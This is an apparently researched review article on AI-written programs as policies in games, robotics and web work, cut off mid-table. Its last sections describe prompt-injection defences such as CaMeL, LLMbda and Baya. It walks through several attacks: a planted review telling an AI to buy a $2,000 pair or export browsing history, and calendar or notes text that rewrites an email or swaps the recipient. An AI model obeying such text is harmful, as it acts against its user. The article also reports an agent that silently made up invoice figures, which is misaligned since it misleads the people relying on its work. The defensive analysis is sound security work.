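Zhang and colleagues gave the AI more help by letting OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, read the source code of each game or simulator before writing a program. They compared the programs with model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns what to do without also learning to predict what will happen. The programs did better in 15 of the 16 tasks that allowed practice. The exception was a StarCraft II battle of eight soldiers against nine, in which the programs won 85% of the time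 and the networks won 95%.

The programs often needed far fewer steps than the other methods. In a small maze with a key and a locked door, they first reached an 80% success rate after 1,789 steps on average. DreamerV3, which also learns to predict its surroundings, took 400,000 steps, and the model-free method had still not reached that rate after 10 million. The gap was much smaller for a simulated two-legged walker, where the programs reached the target after 529,773 steps and the model-free method after 633,333. Writing each program cost about $1 to $26 on average, depending on the type of task.

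These results are impressive, but the model-free methods were not the strongest available for comparison. The one used in the mazes did poorly when the task required remembering earlier observations, whereas the programs stored information during each episode. Methods that learn to predict did better than the programs in four of the 16 tasks, including both tasks with the two-legged walker. More training can also close the gap. Ahmed and colleagues' programs beat PPO, a standard model-free method, in all six Atari games when PPO had trained for 100,000 steps, but in only three when it had trained for 20 million.

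In robotics, AI-written programs can also be compared with planners that engineers build by hand. Merler and colleagues tested programs on simulated tasks such as packing parts onto a rack and clearing obstacles to reach an object. Hand-built planners were available for 16 of these tasks and solved 47% of the problems. Programs by GPT-6 Astra solved 95%, and programs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 82%. The AI had a budget of $20 per program, a simulator to experiment in, and no ready-made robot skills. On tasks where the number of objects varied, Astra's programs used half a second of computing time per problem, compared with 29 seconds for the planners.

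This is the best evidence that AI-written programs can handle physical tasks, since all the test problems were new. But the simulator gave every program each object's exact position, so none of them had to recognise anything through a camera. Results also varied a lot between attempts. Opus wrote five programs in separate runs for a task that involved putting cubes on a shelf, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Anyone relying on such a program would have to test that program itself, because the model's average success rate is a poor guide to how well any one program works.

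### Reading a StarCraft program

Zhang and colleagues print some of their programs, including one for a StarCraft II battle in which three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots. Stalkers shoot from a distance, and Zealots have to get close to attack. Each unit runs its own copy of the program and sees only what is near it. In simplified form, the rule for a Stalker is:

```
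if nearest_zealot < 2.8:
    retreat()
elif steps_since_last_shot < 4 and nearest_zealot < 5.7:
    retreat()
elif enemy_in_range:
    shoot()
else:
    approach()
```

A Stalker always backs away from a Zealot closer than 2.8 map units. Just after firing, it backs away from a Zealot up to 5.7 units away, presumably because it can't fire again immediately and loses nothing by moving. The result is kiting, a well-known tactic in which a unit shoots, retreats, and shoots again.

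The program chooses a direction by adding up a push away from every visible enemy. If *p_i* is the position of enemy *i* relative to the Stalker and *d_i* is its distance, the total push is −Σ *p_i*/*d_i*². An enemy 1 unit away therefore pushes three times as hard as one 3 units away.

The Zealots follow a different rule. Each one gives every visible enemy Stalker a score and goes for the lowest:

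*s* = 0.2*h* + 0.1*k* + 2(*d*/9)

Here *h* and *k* are the fractions of the enemy's health and shield that remain, and *d* is its distance. The first two terms add 0.3 for an undamaged Stalker, as much as 1.35 map units of distance adds. So a Zealot will attack a nearly dead Stalker instead of an undamaged one only if the nearly dead one is less than about 1.35 units farther away.

The Zealots use the same formula and often see the same enemies, so they tend to pick the same target without exchanging messages. In one recorded battle, all five attacked a single Stalker from step 16 to step 25, then switched together to another. The programs won every test battle on this map and lost 39% of their units. Networks trained with QMIX, a standard method for teams, won 6% of battles and lost nearly all their units.

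The full program is longer and includes rules that are just as easy to read but suit only one map and one starting position. For example, the Zealots move in one fixed direction for the first six steps and in another until step 14. The program did badly when Zhang and colleagues shortened the distance that units can see.

### Joints, torques and opponents

Programs struggle most when they must set the torque, or turning force, at every joint of a robot. PromptPO did worse than trained networks in four of six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the actions are mostly torques. It matched or beat them in all four simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, where the program sets how far the hand moves and other software works out the joints. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest that the model does well when it can reason about actions in words. Moving a hand two centimetres left is easy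 to understand, but few people could say what torque an elbow needs halfway through a stride.

CaP-X's result about ready-made functions fits this explanation. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work with robots, also finds that success depends on how abstract the robot's controls are. With suitable controls, AI can be much faster than people. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, teams of people programmed a four-legged robot. Claude Opus 4.7 later repeated every task the teams had managed, without human help, in about a twentieth of the fastest team's time.

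Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness when the AI had to write programs for simulated walking and running from recordings alone. On a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is expert level, the programs averaged 59.9, compared with 80.6 for the best learning method. On tasks with a robotic hand, the programs scored 17.4, while a neural network trained by simple imitation scored 34.8.

Torques may not explain all of this, because the AI also couldn't test its programs. When it could practise with the two-legged walker, which it moved through hip and knee joints, its programs scored 296 and PPO scored 209. Without practice, the AI chose one program written from recordings because it copied the actions in successful recordings more accurately than an alternative. When the researchers ran that program, the walker ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes.

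These programs were also less readable. The examples that Zhang and colleagues describe use regression instead of short rules, predicting an action from similar moments in the recordings. One program for a hopping robot drew on 48,000 recorded moments. A person can read the procedure but can't tell from it what the robot will do. So on the hardest control tasks, people may lose both performance and much of the benefit of having a program.

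Ahmed and colleagues have a partial solution. The model writes a list of meaningful quantities φ, such as the body's tilt or forward speed, and a numerical search finds a table of weights *W* that turns them into torques:

action = clip(*W*φ(*o*, *t*), *a*_min, *a*_max)

Here *o* is the current observation, *t* is the time step, and clipping keeps each torque within the allowed range. A reader can understand every quantity in φ and see which ones have large weights, but nobody chose the individual weights for specific reasons. The method worked well for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, which covered 213 metres in 1,000 steps.

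Other scores in the same tests were misleading. Some of the simulated robots earn points at every step for staying upright, so a program can earn points without moving the robot forward. The program for a humanoid earned 473 points, but the robot typically ended up 44 centimetres behind where it started. A hopping robot and a walking robot moved only 1.5 and 3.1 metres, respectively, in 1,000 steps. A badly chosen score causes the same problem for neural networks.

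Developers can also have the coding agent train a policy instead of writing one. *Embodied First Exam* describes ENPIRE, a system in which agents reset a scene, run a policy, check the result and improve the policy. The policies succeeded 99% of the time at delicate jobs such as organising a box of pins. But if the trained policy is a neural network, the AI has built something that people can't read, and most of the safety argument for writing programs no longer applies.

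Long tasks are also difficult because a robot program is often a chain of movements, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* notes that the chance of failure grows with each one. If each of ten movements works 95% of the time, the whole chain works only 60% of the time, unless the program checks its progress and recovers from mistakes. In the study by Merler and colleagues, even Astra's programs solved only 3% of problems in one sweeping task and 14% in a task that involved pouring. Some programs avoided the difficulty. In another sweeping task, the best one picked up the cubes instead of using the sweeper and solved every instance.

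Two-player games are different because the best move depends on what the opponent will do. Lou and colleagues tested complete programs only on one-player games. They explain that a program for a two-player game often has to search through possible continuations during play, which would require the AI to first write an accurate simulator of the game. For games such as chess, they instead used a program to check whether moves were legal, while Gemini-2.5-Flash still chose the moves. With this help, it won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 38%. This is a useful improvement, but the AI is still acting directly, with a program filtering its moves.

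A fixed program can still search. Stockfish does so in chess, and some of PromptPO's programs for grid mazes run a planning algorithm at every step. The StarCraft programs didn't search, but still did well against opponents. None of these studies demonstrates an AI writing a strong program for a deep two-player strategy game from scratch.

### How much comes from the source code, and how much from memory?

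Real settings such as a company's warehouse or a patient's body have no source code for an AI to read, so it matters how much these results depend on having the code. Zhang and colleagues repeated their 16 tasks without letting the AI read the environments' source code. The programs did worse than before in eight tasks, better in three and the same in five. They still beat the model-free networks in 15 of the 16, so access to the code doesn't explain the main result.

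Source code helped more when the AI couldn't practise. In one set of kitchen tasks, the AI had only recordings, few of which showed complete success. Its programs scored 96 with the code and 41 without it. The code specified exactly when an object counted as in the right place, so the AI could sort the recordings by what each sequence of actions had achieved.

Merler and colleagues found that access to the source code raised average success from 74% to 84% for Opus and from 86% to 95% for Astra. Letting the models run experiments mattered more than giving them the code. Under an older method, Opus had the source code and the same budget but saw only fixed error reports and could not run its own tests, and its programs solved 28% of the problems.

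Tests can miss an error when a program correctly carries out the wrong specification. This happened in a sorting task where Astra, without access to the source code, had to work out from rewards and pictures which cube belonged in which bin. It guessed that the order in which the simulator listed the cubes determined the bin. The resulting programs worked with four cubes, so small tests couldn't reveal the mistake, but they failed every time with 20. When Astra could read the code, its programs looked up each cube's correct bin, and average success rose from 43% to 95%.

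The AI may also have seen the tests before. Most of these games and simulators are public, and so are many solutions to them. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that Gemini 3 Pro reproduced the map of a maze from its published documentation, although it had no internet access. They replaced the map with a new one and generated new grid worlds, without telling the model what each type of square did. PromptPO still matched the trained networks on these new tests, and in three of the five grid worlds it found nearly the best possible route.

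Those results make pure memorisation unlikely, and Merler and colleagues also saw the AI measure things that it couldn't have remembered. In one run, Opus started with a rough model of a robot arm, moved the arm while it held a cube, and used the cube's position to reduce the model's average error from 38.9 millimetres to 1.8. But general knowledge still helps, and it can end up in a program as an assumption. The Minesweeper program that Lou and colleagues print assumes that the board has ten mines, which is reasonable for a standard small board but would skew the program's guesses on any other.

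For some games, a search algorithm finds better programs than a language model writes. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) compared Codex with a search that systematically builds short programs and tests them. The search used no language model and ran on a laptop, and it did substantially better than Codex working alone. Codex was more useful for proposing a program's overall structure, with gaps for the search to fill. Short rules are easy to find by brute force when a computer can test them thousands of times, and many of the games in this field need little more than such rules.

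## How much office and web work can a fixed program do?

AI-written programs did well in games and simulators, which have fixed rules and a score. Office and web work is less structured, because much of it involves reading what other people have written. But researchers estimate that a fixed program could do 81% of the tasks in one well-known web benchmark without help, and the rest if it could call a language model to interpret text. The estimate covers short, clearly stated tasks on websites with ideal controls, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast for office work in general.

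### Three kinds of task

Chow and colleagues, who built Baya, divide web tasks into three kinds:

- A program can do some tasks alone. Adding the best-rated headphones under $200 to a cart takes a search, a sort and one known action.
- Other tasks have known steps, but a model has to interpret text along the way. A program can fetch every review of those headphones, for example, and then make a bounded model call to summarise them.
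- In the remaining tasks, such as doing whatever the emails in an inbox ask for, the steps depend on what the AI finds.

Piet and colleagues went through the 860 tasks in WebArena to find out how common each kind is. WebArena is a benchmark of simulated websites that includes a shop, a forum, a map, Wikipedia and the code-hosting service GitLab. They judged that a program could do 699 (81%) alone and the other 161 (19%) with bounded model calls. No task had steps that depended on instructions found while doing it.

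A program could do 91% of the GitLab tasks without a model, but only 2 of the 23 Wikipedia tasks, because tasks such as finding someone's birthplace require reading an article. On the other websites, a program would need a model mainly for judgements, such as which reviews are negative, or for background knowledge, such as which city a user means by "Liberty Bell city".

These figures come from the judgments of six annotators, not from running programs. The annotators asked whether someone could write the program for each task in advance, given the user's request and a complete, reliable set of functions for the website. One annotator labelled each website's tasks, and the group then discussed the labels until everyone agreed, so there is no measure of how often independent annotators would disagree.

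The assumption about functions is generous, since the forum's own programming interface supports only 33% of its 129 tasks. The third kind is also defined narrowly, because it covers only tasks in which the website supplies new instructions. If a user asks for "furnture", a program may search for exactly that, find nothing and stop, while an agent acting directly would probably notice the typo and search again. This is still labeled as a task that a program can do alone.

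Chow and colleagues tested Baya on 581 tasks from four of the websites, but first had to build the missing functions by hand. They left out unclear or impossible tasks and all 31 that involved more than one site. Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of the tasks. Acting agents that had the same functions and could also use a browser completed 66.7%. Baya had chances to rewrite failed programs, which may account for some of its lead.

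The acting agents did better on some websites. On the shop's management pages, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna completed 89.3% of the tasks, compared with 78.7% for Baya with the same model. Some jobs are easier to do on the web page. A customer can reorder an item by clicking "Reorder", but a program has to find the old order, create a cart, add the item, fill in the shipping and billing details, and submit the new order.

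The annotators thought that 16% of tasks on these four websites needed a model, but only 13 of Baya's 627 programs (2.1%) contained a model call. Another 105 programs used approximate text matching, which is ordinary code. Some tasks may need less interpretation than the annotators thought, but some programs may also have matched words when the task required understanding a sentence.

### How far does WebArena resemble real work?

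*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents with a US government database of occupations. One of them, WebArena, covers 9 of 23 job families (39.1%) and 18 of 41 skills (43.9%). A job family or skill counts as covered if even one task matches it, so these figures don't mean that WebArena represents 39% of work.

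Across all 43 benchmarks, only 1.4% of the examples involve management, although 88% of management work is digital. Only 0.3% involve legal work, which is 70% digital. The researchers conclude that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to state and check. Fixed programs are also best suited to those tasks, so the 81% probably overstates what programs can do across office work as a whole.

WebArena's tasks are also short, taking the best agents an average of 5.9 steps each. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave agents 16 jobs that were more realistic, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's web page, and the agents took 33.8 steps on average. A longer job is more likely to involve something that the program's writer didn't foresee.

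The same study sorts office work by how easily code can do it. Cleaning a spreadsheet is easy to program. Designing a logo is possible in code, but there is no obvious method. Extracting figures from photographs of bills depends on vision, so no set of rules can guarantee the right answer. When one agent couldn't read some bills, it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without telling anyone. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably read the bills better, but a fixed program would still have to call one.

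### Compiled AI

*Compiled AI*, the study by Trooskens and colleagues that includes the health insurance example, is the most detailed test of fixed programs for office work. The lead researchers work at XY.AI Labs, a company that builds such systems, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

They define compiled AI by three conditions. A model writes the program once, before the program handles any real work. No model chooses the steps while the program runs, and any model call has a format that the program fixes in advance. Finally, every program must pass four checks before anyone uses it:

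1. **Security.** Software scans the code for known weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or openings for an attacker to run database commands.
2. **Syntax.** Other tools check that the code is valid and that it uses each type of data consistently.
3. **Execution.** The program runs on sample inputs in a sandbox.
4. **Accuracy.** The system compares the program's outputs with known correct answers.

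If a program fails a check, the model gets the error messages and tries again. The model has limited room for mistakes because it writes only 20 to 50 lines of business rules, which the system inserts into a template people have already tested.

One experiment used 400 items from a standard test of function calling, in which the system has to pick the right function for a request in ordinary language and fill in its inputs. The programs got 384 items right (96%), and only the accuracy check caught the 16 wrong answers. In a separate test, the security scan caught 15 of 20 deliberately unsafe pieces of code and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless ones.

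### How many runs does a program need to pay for itself?

Writing a program costs more than asking a model to do a job once, but running the program may cost nothing in tokens. Suppose writing it takes *G* tokens, having a model do the job takes *A* tokens per run, and the program's own model calls take *P* tokens per run. The two approaches cost the same after *N* runs, where

*N* = *G* / (*A* − *P*)

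In the function-calling test, *G* was 9,600, *A* was 552 and *P* was 0. Since 9,600 / 552 = 17.4, the program has used fewer tokens in total from the 18th run onward. After 1,000 runs, the model would have used 552,000 tokens, about 57 times as many as the program.

A program that makes bounded model calls takes more runs to break even. It would need about 63 runs if its calls used 400 tokens per run, and it would never break even if they used 552 or more. Trooskens and colleagues don't report how many tokens their programs with model calls use.

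It's also unclear whether their test involved any useful repetition. They count 16 failures among 400 compilations, which implies that the model wrote a separate program for each item. Rerunning one of these programs would only answer the same request again, and a stored copy of the answer would do that just as well. If each program took 9,600 tokens, writing all 400 took 3.84 million, compared with 220,800 for asking the model about each item once. Compiling saves tokens only if one program can handle many different inputs.

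*Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) gives a more realistic example. A user with a table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife wants to know which species caused the highest total damage costs. The model sees a short description of the columns, but none of the rows, and writes a program that adds up the costs. Canada geese come first, at $15.4 million. When next year's reports arrive in a file with the same structure, the saved program checks that the columns it needs are there and produces a new ranking without the model.

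For jobs like this, 17 runs may be too pessimistic, because an acting agent typically uses far more than 552 tokens. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), which describes workflows in production, gives figures of 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per run for agents, 1,000 to 5,000 for programs with model calls, and zero for programs without them. But writing a program for a longer job also costs more. Baya averaged $0.70 and more than five minutes per task, while an acting agent with the same functions averaged $0.34 and less than a minute and a half. If a typical Baya program could be reused without changes, it would become cheaper than the agent on the third run.

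None of these figures includes people's time. At the prices Trooskens and colleagues use, asking the model directly costs about 2 cents per request. If a company pays someone $50 to spend an hour checking a program, it needs more than 2,300 runs to recover that expense alone. Careful checking is easy to justify for a program that runs thousands of times, but usually hard to justify on cost alone for a one-off task.

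### How often do agents repeat themselves?

Programs could take over much of the work of agents that act directly if those agents mostly repeat the same routine decisions. Jaber and Jaber (2026), who work at RightNow AI, tried to measure this in *AUTO*. Their system, also called AUTO, records an agent's steps and turns the repetitive ones into programs. They gave an agent the same inputs at least twice and counted a step as deterministic if its output was identical every time, with no errors. Of 560 steps, 87.1% met this standard.

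That percentage depends heavily on which tasks they chose. They designed 20 to 40 inputs for each type of task instead of recording a company's real work.

| Step | Number of steps | Same output every time |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Sorting support tickets | 80 | 100% |
| Extracting fields from text | 80 | 100% |
| Routing requests according to a policy | 80 | 100% |
| Inbox: classifying messages | 80 | 100% |
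| Inbox: using a tool | 80 | 100% |
| Inbox: setting priorities | 80 | 92.5% |
| Inbox: writing summaries | 80 | 17.5% |

Summaries made up one-seventh of the steps. If they had made up half, with the same results for each type of step, the total would have been 58%, so an office that mostly writes reports would score much lower than one that mostly sorts tickets.

Repeating an output is also much easier than following a rule that someone could write down. A neural network with no randomness always gives the same output for the same input, however complicated its reasoning. The agent's outputs never varied on field extraction, but AUTO couldn't turn that task into a program because its program-writing methods couldn't handle outputs with several named fields. At one point, a model proposed a program that always gave the same answer, and AUTO rejected it after testing it on another input.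 So the 87.1% measures how consistent an agent was on a set of routine tasks, and is weak evidence of how much of its work a program could do.

### When a program has to read

Trooskens and colleagues' second experiment shows how much a model can add. They used 5,680 invoices from hundreds of sellers, with different layouts and many errors from the software that converted the scans to text. The system had to extract key fields, such as the invoice number, date and total, as well as each item billed.

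| Approach | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Median time |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Fixed text patterns, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.0006 seconds |
| Fixed program with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds |
| Model asked directly | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |

The patterns did worst on customer names and amounts of money, getting about one in ten right. With bounded model calls, the program matched the model on key fields and did better on line items, so fixing the steps in advance did not reduce accuracy for this job.

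But a fifth of the key fields were still wrong. If errors are independent, an invoice with three key fields has only a 51% chance of having all three right (0.8³). A company would need further checks before paying bills from this data. All these results come from Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes.

Some companies already use fixed programs that call a model. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a program at the Chinese technology company Alibaba that investigates servers running out of memory. Experts defined the procedure, and the program calls a model only twice per incident, to explain the likely cause and to suggest a fix. An engineer reviews every draft report. The time from alert to reviewed draft fell from about 30 minutes to 5, and engineers accept about 60% of the drafts unchanged.

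The largest safety gain came from a rule that stops the program from copying a server's memory while the server is handling customers' requests, because copying briefly freezes the server. About six copies per quarter were made on live servers before the rule, and none afterwards. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, not a controlled experiment, but the result is easy to believe because the rule directly blocks such copies.

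Qiu and colleagues also tested the approach on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an AI plans trips that must satisfy many conditions. Their program produced a fully acceptable plan 35.56% of the time, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a system of several cooperating agents that used the same model. Code is particularly good at enforcing simple rules, such as never visiting the same restaurant twice. But the program broke more of the users' explicit requirements than ATLAS (336 to 265), because its fixed checks focused on common-sense rules.

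The paper reports only 11 broken common-sense rules in 1,000 plans, but also that 46% of plans broke at least one. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the exact percentages make it seem.

These programs took less work to write than one might expect. The server program has 332 lines, and the one for handling leave requests has 87. Of 53 workflows that people wrote with an AI's help, more than 90% passed their checks within five rounds of discussion. Several of the others stalled because the business rules contradicted each other, and someone would have to resolve those contradictions before any program could follow the rules.

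A program can also give the model a larger role than filling in a field. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) describes a tool that updates how Bloomberg packages its Python software. Ordinary code classifies each job, collects the relevant information and checks the result. The tool calls a model to make the change, repair it if a check fails, and describe it for the developers who decide whether to accept it. The tool has about 4,300 lines of ordinary Python and only 230 that deal with the model, but these counts are a poor measure of how the work is divided, because the model makes the change itself. For one type of file with a regular format, Bloomberg could remove the model.

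### Where a misreading still decides the outcome

In Trooskens and colleagues' health insurance example, patients qualify for the drug if they have type 2 diabetes, or if they have a BMI of at least 30 and earlier treatments have failed. The model can't change this rule, but it supplies every fact the rule uses.

Take a patient with a BMI of 34 and an A1c (the blood-sugar measure) of 5.6, who has no diabetes and hasn't tried other treatments. The right decision under the rule is a denial. Here is what the printed program would do if the model made a single mistake:

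| The model's mistake | What the program does |
| :- | :- |
| Reads the A1c as 56 | Sends the case to a person |
| Reads the A1c as 6.5 | Denies the request, correctly |
| Reads the BMI as 43 | Denies the request, correctly |
| Takes the mother's diabetes for the patient's | Approves the request, wrongly |
| Takes a planned treatment for one that failed | Approves the request, wrongly |

The program sends a case to a person if the A1c is outside the range from 3 to 20. But the rule never uses the A1c, so an out-of-range value matters only because it suggests the model may have misread other things too. The program doesn't check the yes-or-no fields for diabetes and failed treatments, though each can change the outcome. A range check wouldn't help with these fields, because both answers are always possible.

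Mistakes can hurt patients as well as the insurer. If the model overlooks a failed treatment, the program will apply its rule correctly and still deny the drug to a patient with a BMI of 34 who qualifies for it.

The fixed rule makes such errors easier to trace. Each approval comes with a reason, such as "Type 2 Diabetes Diagnosis", so a reviewer knows which fact to look for in the chart. But the printed log entry contains only the decision and the version of the rules, not the values the model extracted. To find out how often the model gets the deciding fields wrong, the insurer would have to store those values and have people check a sample against the charts.

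## What does fixing the program in advance protect against?

The model in the health insurance example misread charts by accident, but an attacker can also cause errors deliberately through prompt injection. Fixing the program in advance prevents the worst result, in which a stranger's text makes an AI do something the user never asked for. It offers much less protection against text that gives the program false information.

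### Why acting agents are exposed

A language model receives its instructions and its data as a single stream of text. If a user asks an agent to compare headphones, that stream contains both the request and the customers' reviews. Software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one kind of text and ignore them in another.

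Each time an acting agent picks an action, it reads a stream that includes every page it has seen so far, so one hostile sentence can influence every later choice. The agent also usually works under the user's login, so it can do whatever the user can.

More reliable tools don't stop instructions hidden in data from changing what an agent does. Piet and colleagues describe an agent with a reliable function for fetching reviews. The user asks for a summary, a review contains an instruction to buy something, and the agent calls `add_to_cart`. Both functions work as documented, but the user never asked to buy anything.

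Developers can train models to resist such text or add software that detects it, but these defences only work most of the time. Willison calls 99% a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. If 100 attempts each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Developers can also have the user approve each step, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading.

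### A hostile review

Suppose a user wants the best-rated headphones under $200, and an attacker has posted a review of a $2,000 pair with instructions for any AI that reads it to ignore the budget and buy that pair. An agent that acts directly may read these instructions while it decides what to click, and follow them.

The fixed program for this task compares only prices, stock and ratings. It never fetches the text of a review, so the attacker's instruction has no effect. Fake five-star reviews could still raise the rating of a cheaper pair and get it into the cart. That trick also works on people, and Piet and colleagues don't count it as an attack on the AI.

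The program is more exposed if the user cares about comfort, which the shop doesn't record as a number. A model then has to read the reviews:

```
options = [p for p in search_products("noise cancelling headphones")
           if p.in_stock and p.price < 200]
scores = {p.sku: ask_model("How comfortable are these, from 1 to 5?",
                           get_reviews(p.sku))
          for p in options}
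if scores:
    add_to_cart(max(scores, key=scores.get))
```

An injected review can now make the model answer 5. The software running the program can check that the answer is a number from 1 to 5, but not whether it is right.

| What the attacker posts | Acting agent | Program that uses star ratings | Program that has a model read reviews |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| An instruction to buy the $2,000 pair | May buy it | No effect | No effect, because the price filter has removed it |
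| An instruction to export the user's browsing history | May export it | No effect | No effect, because no line does this |
| An instruction to give a $150 pair top marks | May choose it | No effect | May choose it |
| Fake five-star reviews of a $150 pair | May choose it | May choose it | May choose it |

Piet and colleagues use "control-flow hijacking" for attacks that add new actions and "outcome manipulation" for attacks that only change the result of the user's own task. Fixing the program in advance rules out hijacking and limits manipulation to choices the program already contains.

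The program above also limits manipulation by making a separate model call for each product, so a hostile review can raise its own product's score but can't lower a rival's. If one call read all the reviews together, a single review could change every score. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this separation for jobs such as finding invoices in a folder, where a malicious file could then affect only whether it gets counted as an invoice.

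### When the attacker changes an address

Outcome manipulation can do serious harm. In another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The program reads the calendar, has a model format it, and emails the result to the address the user gave. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the whole email, so the boss might receive a resignation letter.

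The danger is greater if the recipient's address also comes from untrusted data. Willison describes a user who wants to send Bob a document, where the document's name and Bob's address are both in meeting notes. A model has to extract the address, so anyone who can plant text in the notes can make the model return a different address. The program then sends a private document to the attacker, even though it follows only the planned steps.

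Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed a system called CaMeL to deal with this problem, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answers.
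4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a security rule checks the labels and allows or blocks the call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these rules as short Python functions.

Bob's address comes from the notes, so it carries an "untrusted" label. If the rule for sending email requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the email or prompts the user to approve the address.

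Debenedetti and colleagues write that prompt injection attacks are "not fully solved", partly because someone has to write and maintain the rules. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Users may also tire of approving exceptions.

### How much do the labels add?

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools for jobs such as banking and travel. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure on this benchmark than several simpler defences, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

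Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a larger drop in task completion when they reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of the runs with the label checks off and 38% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 71% and 38%. The sample is small, but the drop was large with both models.

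Fixing the program in advance stops many attacks even without labels. In 97 of 144 combinations of a task and an attack, the attack required an action that a sensible program for the task would never include. For example, an attempt to steal money fails if the user only asked for a summary of recent payments. In the other 47, the program might contain every action the attacker needed.

Even with the label checks off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of the 622 attack runs that CaMeL completed. The checks therefore prevented very few attacks in this test, and they reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. They would probably be more useful against a real attacker, who could work out which values a program is likely to use and target those, whereas the benchmark uses nine fixed attacks per task.

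Two of the five successes came from the group of 97, where a fixed program should have been enough. The user had asked the AI to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The AI wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's text determined which branches ran. The program was fixed before anyone opened the file, but text in the file could still determine the actions, as it can with an agent that acts directly. So a program also has to limit which actions the data can trigger.

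### What LLMbda guarantees

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. The interpreter updates a variable's label when the program changes the variable, but not when the program skips a change. A simplified version of their example shows how this can reveal a secret:

```
rich = True
if account.balance <= 10000:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("someone@example.com", "rich!")
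```

If the balance is above $10,000, the program skips the second assignment. The variable `rich` therefore never gets a "secret" label, and the interpreter allows an email that reveals the secret.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language, or calculus, to rule out such gaps. Every value carries a label, and every step passes the labels on, even in code that a model writes during the run. They proved that all programs in the language have a property called noninterference, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem covers the same software that runs their agents.

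In plain words, suppose someone runs a program twice and changes only the untrusted text. Any result without an "untrusted" label must then be equally likely in both runs, except that hostile text may affect whether the program finishes. Let μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) be the probabilities of such a result *q* with the two texts, and let *d*_μ and *d*_ν be the probabilities that the program doesn't finish, for example because a security rule stops it. Then

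½ Σ |μ(*q*) − ν(*q*)| ≤ (*d*_μ + *d*_ν) / 2

The left side measures how much the results differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the program always finishes, the right side is zero and the results have the same probabilities. If it fails to finish 4% of the time with one text and 6% with the other, the difference is at most 0.05.

This guarantee doesn't protect trusted results from data that a program deliberately relabels as trusted. Some tasks need relabelling, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. A second theorem shows that relabelling untrusted data can't expose secrets, but relabelling can still let an attacker's instructions through.

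Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent that is allowed to relabel data. With GPT-5.2 and the label rules always on, it completed 75% of the banking runs, about twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding relabelling blocks this attack, but with Qwen3.7-plus it also reduced the share of runs completed from 75% to 62.5%.

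### Baya

CaMeL and Randori used tools whose effects were known in advance. Websites rarely offer a full set of such tools, so Chow and colleagues had to build Baya's functions by hand. Some actions, such as voting on a forum post, could only be done by clicking on the page, so they wrote browser scripts for these and gave them the same form as the other functions. GitLab alone has 1,028 ready-made operations, so the AI starts with a short catalogue and looks up the details it needs.

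An AI could build these functions much faster, but it would have to explore live pages, where it might encounter an injection. Piet and colleagues warn that the AI could then write a `get_reviews` function that also sends data to an attacker. Every program that used the function would leak data, even if the AI that wrote the program had never seen a hostile page.

During Baya's build stage, the AI has no access to the live site, passwords or the internet, and it can write only to its own working folder. A sandbox enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the AI following instructions. The finished program may use only standard Python, the approved functions and, where necessary, bounded model calls.

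For the same reason, Baya restricts the error messages it sends back to the AI for repairs. A message may identify `category` as an invalid filter, but it may not contain a product description, a username or any other content from the site.

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two acting agents, averaging the results over several models:

| System | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced it | Time per task |
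| :- | -: | -: | -: |
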